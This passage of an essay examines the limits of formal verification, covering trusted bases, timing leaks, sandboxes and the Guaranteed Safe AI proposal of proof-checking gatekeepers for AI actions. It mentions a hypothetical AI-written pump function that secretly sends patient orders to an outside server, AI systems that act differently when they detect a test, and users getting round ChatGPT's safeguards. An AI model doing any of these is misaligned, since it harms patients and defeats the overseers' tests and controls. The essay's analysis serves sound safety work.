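The theorem about lean-zip was still true. It describes the program as a mathematical function, and memory allocation isn't part of that description. To rely on the theorem when running the program, people have to trust everything that turns the function into a running process. For a verified Lean program, the trusted base includes:

| Part | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
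|---|---|---|
| Specification | It omits or misstates a requirement | Running it on right and wrong answers |
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | A second, independent kernel |
| Compiler | It translates the program incorrectly | A proof about the machine code |
| Run-time system | It mishandles memory | Fuzzing, or a proof about the machine code |
| Operating system and hardware | They behave differently from what the proof assumes | Testing the real system |

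The fuzzing is also good evidence that the verification worked where people had applied it. Gopinathan compares the result with an earlier study of the CompCert compiler, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps. The original zlib was not verified, and its *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists several security fixes from 2026, including one for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. Nobody has tested the two libraries in the same way, so these results don't show how much safer lean-zip is.

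### Harm that the specification doesn't mention

Most specifications describe a program's result, but a program can return the right result and still do harm. For example, a function that checks an eight-letter password may have the postcondition that it returns "yes" exactly when the guess is correct. A natural implementation compares one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch. This satisfies the postcondition, but a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the letters one by one. With 26 possible letters, this takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

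A specification can rule this out by requiring that the running time not depend on the password. De Moura gives a similar example from encryption software, where AI-written code might pass every test but take slightly different times for different keys. However, proving that running time doesn't depend on a secret requires a formal model of the machine that includes timing, which ordinary Dafny or Lean specifications leave out.

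Extra network access is easier to prevent. Suppose a model writes a pump function that returns the correct rate but also sends the patient's order to an outside server. The function would still pass the contract about the rate. In a language with declared effects, such as Vera, the function is declared `pure`, meaning that it only calculates a result, and the compiler rejects any network access.

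A sandbox can block the same access without a proof, for programs in any language. It can deny a program access to the network, most files and other programs, whatever its code tries to do. Neither method is complete, since an effect system usually doesn't track time, and a program that needs the network for its job can misuse that access. Both are useful because they list what a program may do and forbid the rest, as Necula's safety policy did, so nobody has to think of every harmful action in advance.

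Even this approach cannot rule out some kinds of harm. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, describes a program that sends harmless-looking requests to a database on the internet, in an order that triggers an unknown bug in the database. Proving that a program never does this would require a formal description of every system it might contact, including undiscovered bugs. It is possible to prove that a program never contacts any other system, but requiring this would rule out many useful programs.

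### Are definitions harder to check than bug reports?

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people find it easier to verify a bug report than a claim that a program has been formally verified. A bug report describes a case in which the program fails, and a reader can reproduce it. To trust a proof that the program works in every case, the reader doesn't have to check the proof itself, but does have to judge the definitions, the model of the program or machine, and the checker. A mistake in any of these can undermine the claim.

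The lean-zip case supports this. Anyone with the 156-byte file could run it and see the crash. A reader of the theorems would have had to notice that none of them referred to the archive code to learn that it was unprotected.

Keles thinks AI has made the problem worse. When verification took years, researchers' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the work and built on it. Keles roughly guesses that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, to far more than those experts can review.

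Keles remains optimistic about verification and mentions several partial answers. Comparator can confirm that a proof matches its stated theorem. Proofs about machine code remove the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base, although Keles considers the remainder very large. Developers can also say which properties they proved and what they assumed instead of calling software "verified", as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did for their 2026 projects.

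Another way to address doubts about a definition is to test it on known cases. When researchers ran postconditions on answers known to be right or wrong, each wrong verdict gave a person a concrete case to check. DeepMind did the same for some of its theorems, using two old Signal bugs. These tests can expose a bad definition but can't show that a definition is complete.

Keles's comparison also has a limit. A bug report is easy to check because it covers only one bug. Even a hundred reports don't show that a program has no other bugs, so they can't replace a proof.

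For some software, even a perfect checker wouldn't help much. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what the engine must do, but whether a seat is comfortable depends partly on taste. A proof can establish particular facts about an interface, such as that every button responds, but not that the interface is good.

### Could proofs make AI systems safe?

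Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs to control what AI systems do in the physical world, as well as the code they write. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model

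Formal verification may produce a proof that covers every case, or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone isn't enough for powerful systems, because testers can miss failures and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day.

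Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, describes a version that closely resembles proof-carrying code, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI system proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple "gatekeeper" checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI system's internal workings.

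Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, which leaves 80 percent that such checks don't address. People and diseases are even harder to model. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life was near the limit of what researchers could do.

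Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the truth lies within the range of possibilities it allows. For example, suppose the pump delivers 21 mg of a drug an hour, and the patient's body clears the drug from between 5 and 15 litres of blood an hour. In a simple model, the level of the drug in the blood settles at the delivery rate divided by the clearance rate, which is between 21 ÷ 15 = 1.4 and 21 ÷ 5 = 4.2 mg per litre. If the safe limit is 5 mg per litre, the dose is safe for every patient in that range, and nobody has to measure a particular patient's clearance.

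But if a patient with failing kidneys clears only 3 litres an hour, the level rises to 7. The proof still holds for the model, but the model doesn't describe this patient. Ammann recommends monitoring the real system and switching to a safer backup when measurements differ from the predictions.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, responds in the comments that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people had a guarantee. This seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor tests whether that world model is right. Still, the objection shows that "guaranteed" is misleading. A newsletter on the subject dropped the word from its title in late 2025 and became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several.

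Another way to avoid modelling the world is to prove something easier. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make a harmful sequence. Omohundro says the proposal is for a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The proof then has to cover only the machine, while biologists judge the list. However, the machine can't make useful sequences that aren't on the list.

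Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Someone who downloads a program can check the proof against the exact file that will run, but someone using a chatbot on a company's servers never sees the program. Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. The identification and the hardware would then become part of the trusted base.

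AI has become better at writing proofs, as both sides expected. Adamczewski found that Claude Opus 4.8 could settle 30 percent of the 492 open conjectures with a budget of $50 each. Dickson doubted whether AI would help as much with modelling and specification. Evidence from software suggests that these are still harder, since AI models' formal descriptions of real systems have often failed to match the code.

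Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. It suits areas that people understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite these narrow areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary.

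Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds agree that AI-written, verified software would be valuable. Ammann says it would contribute to AI safety, because secure software would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it would benefit computer security but not replace work on AI safety itself. He called the wider proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The 2026 proofs about compression and encryption libraries show that the software part of the proposal is feasible. They don't test the more ambitious part, because none required modelling anything beyond a computer and its attackers.
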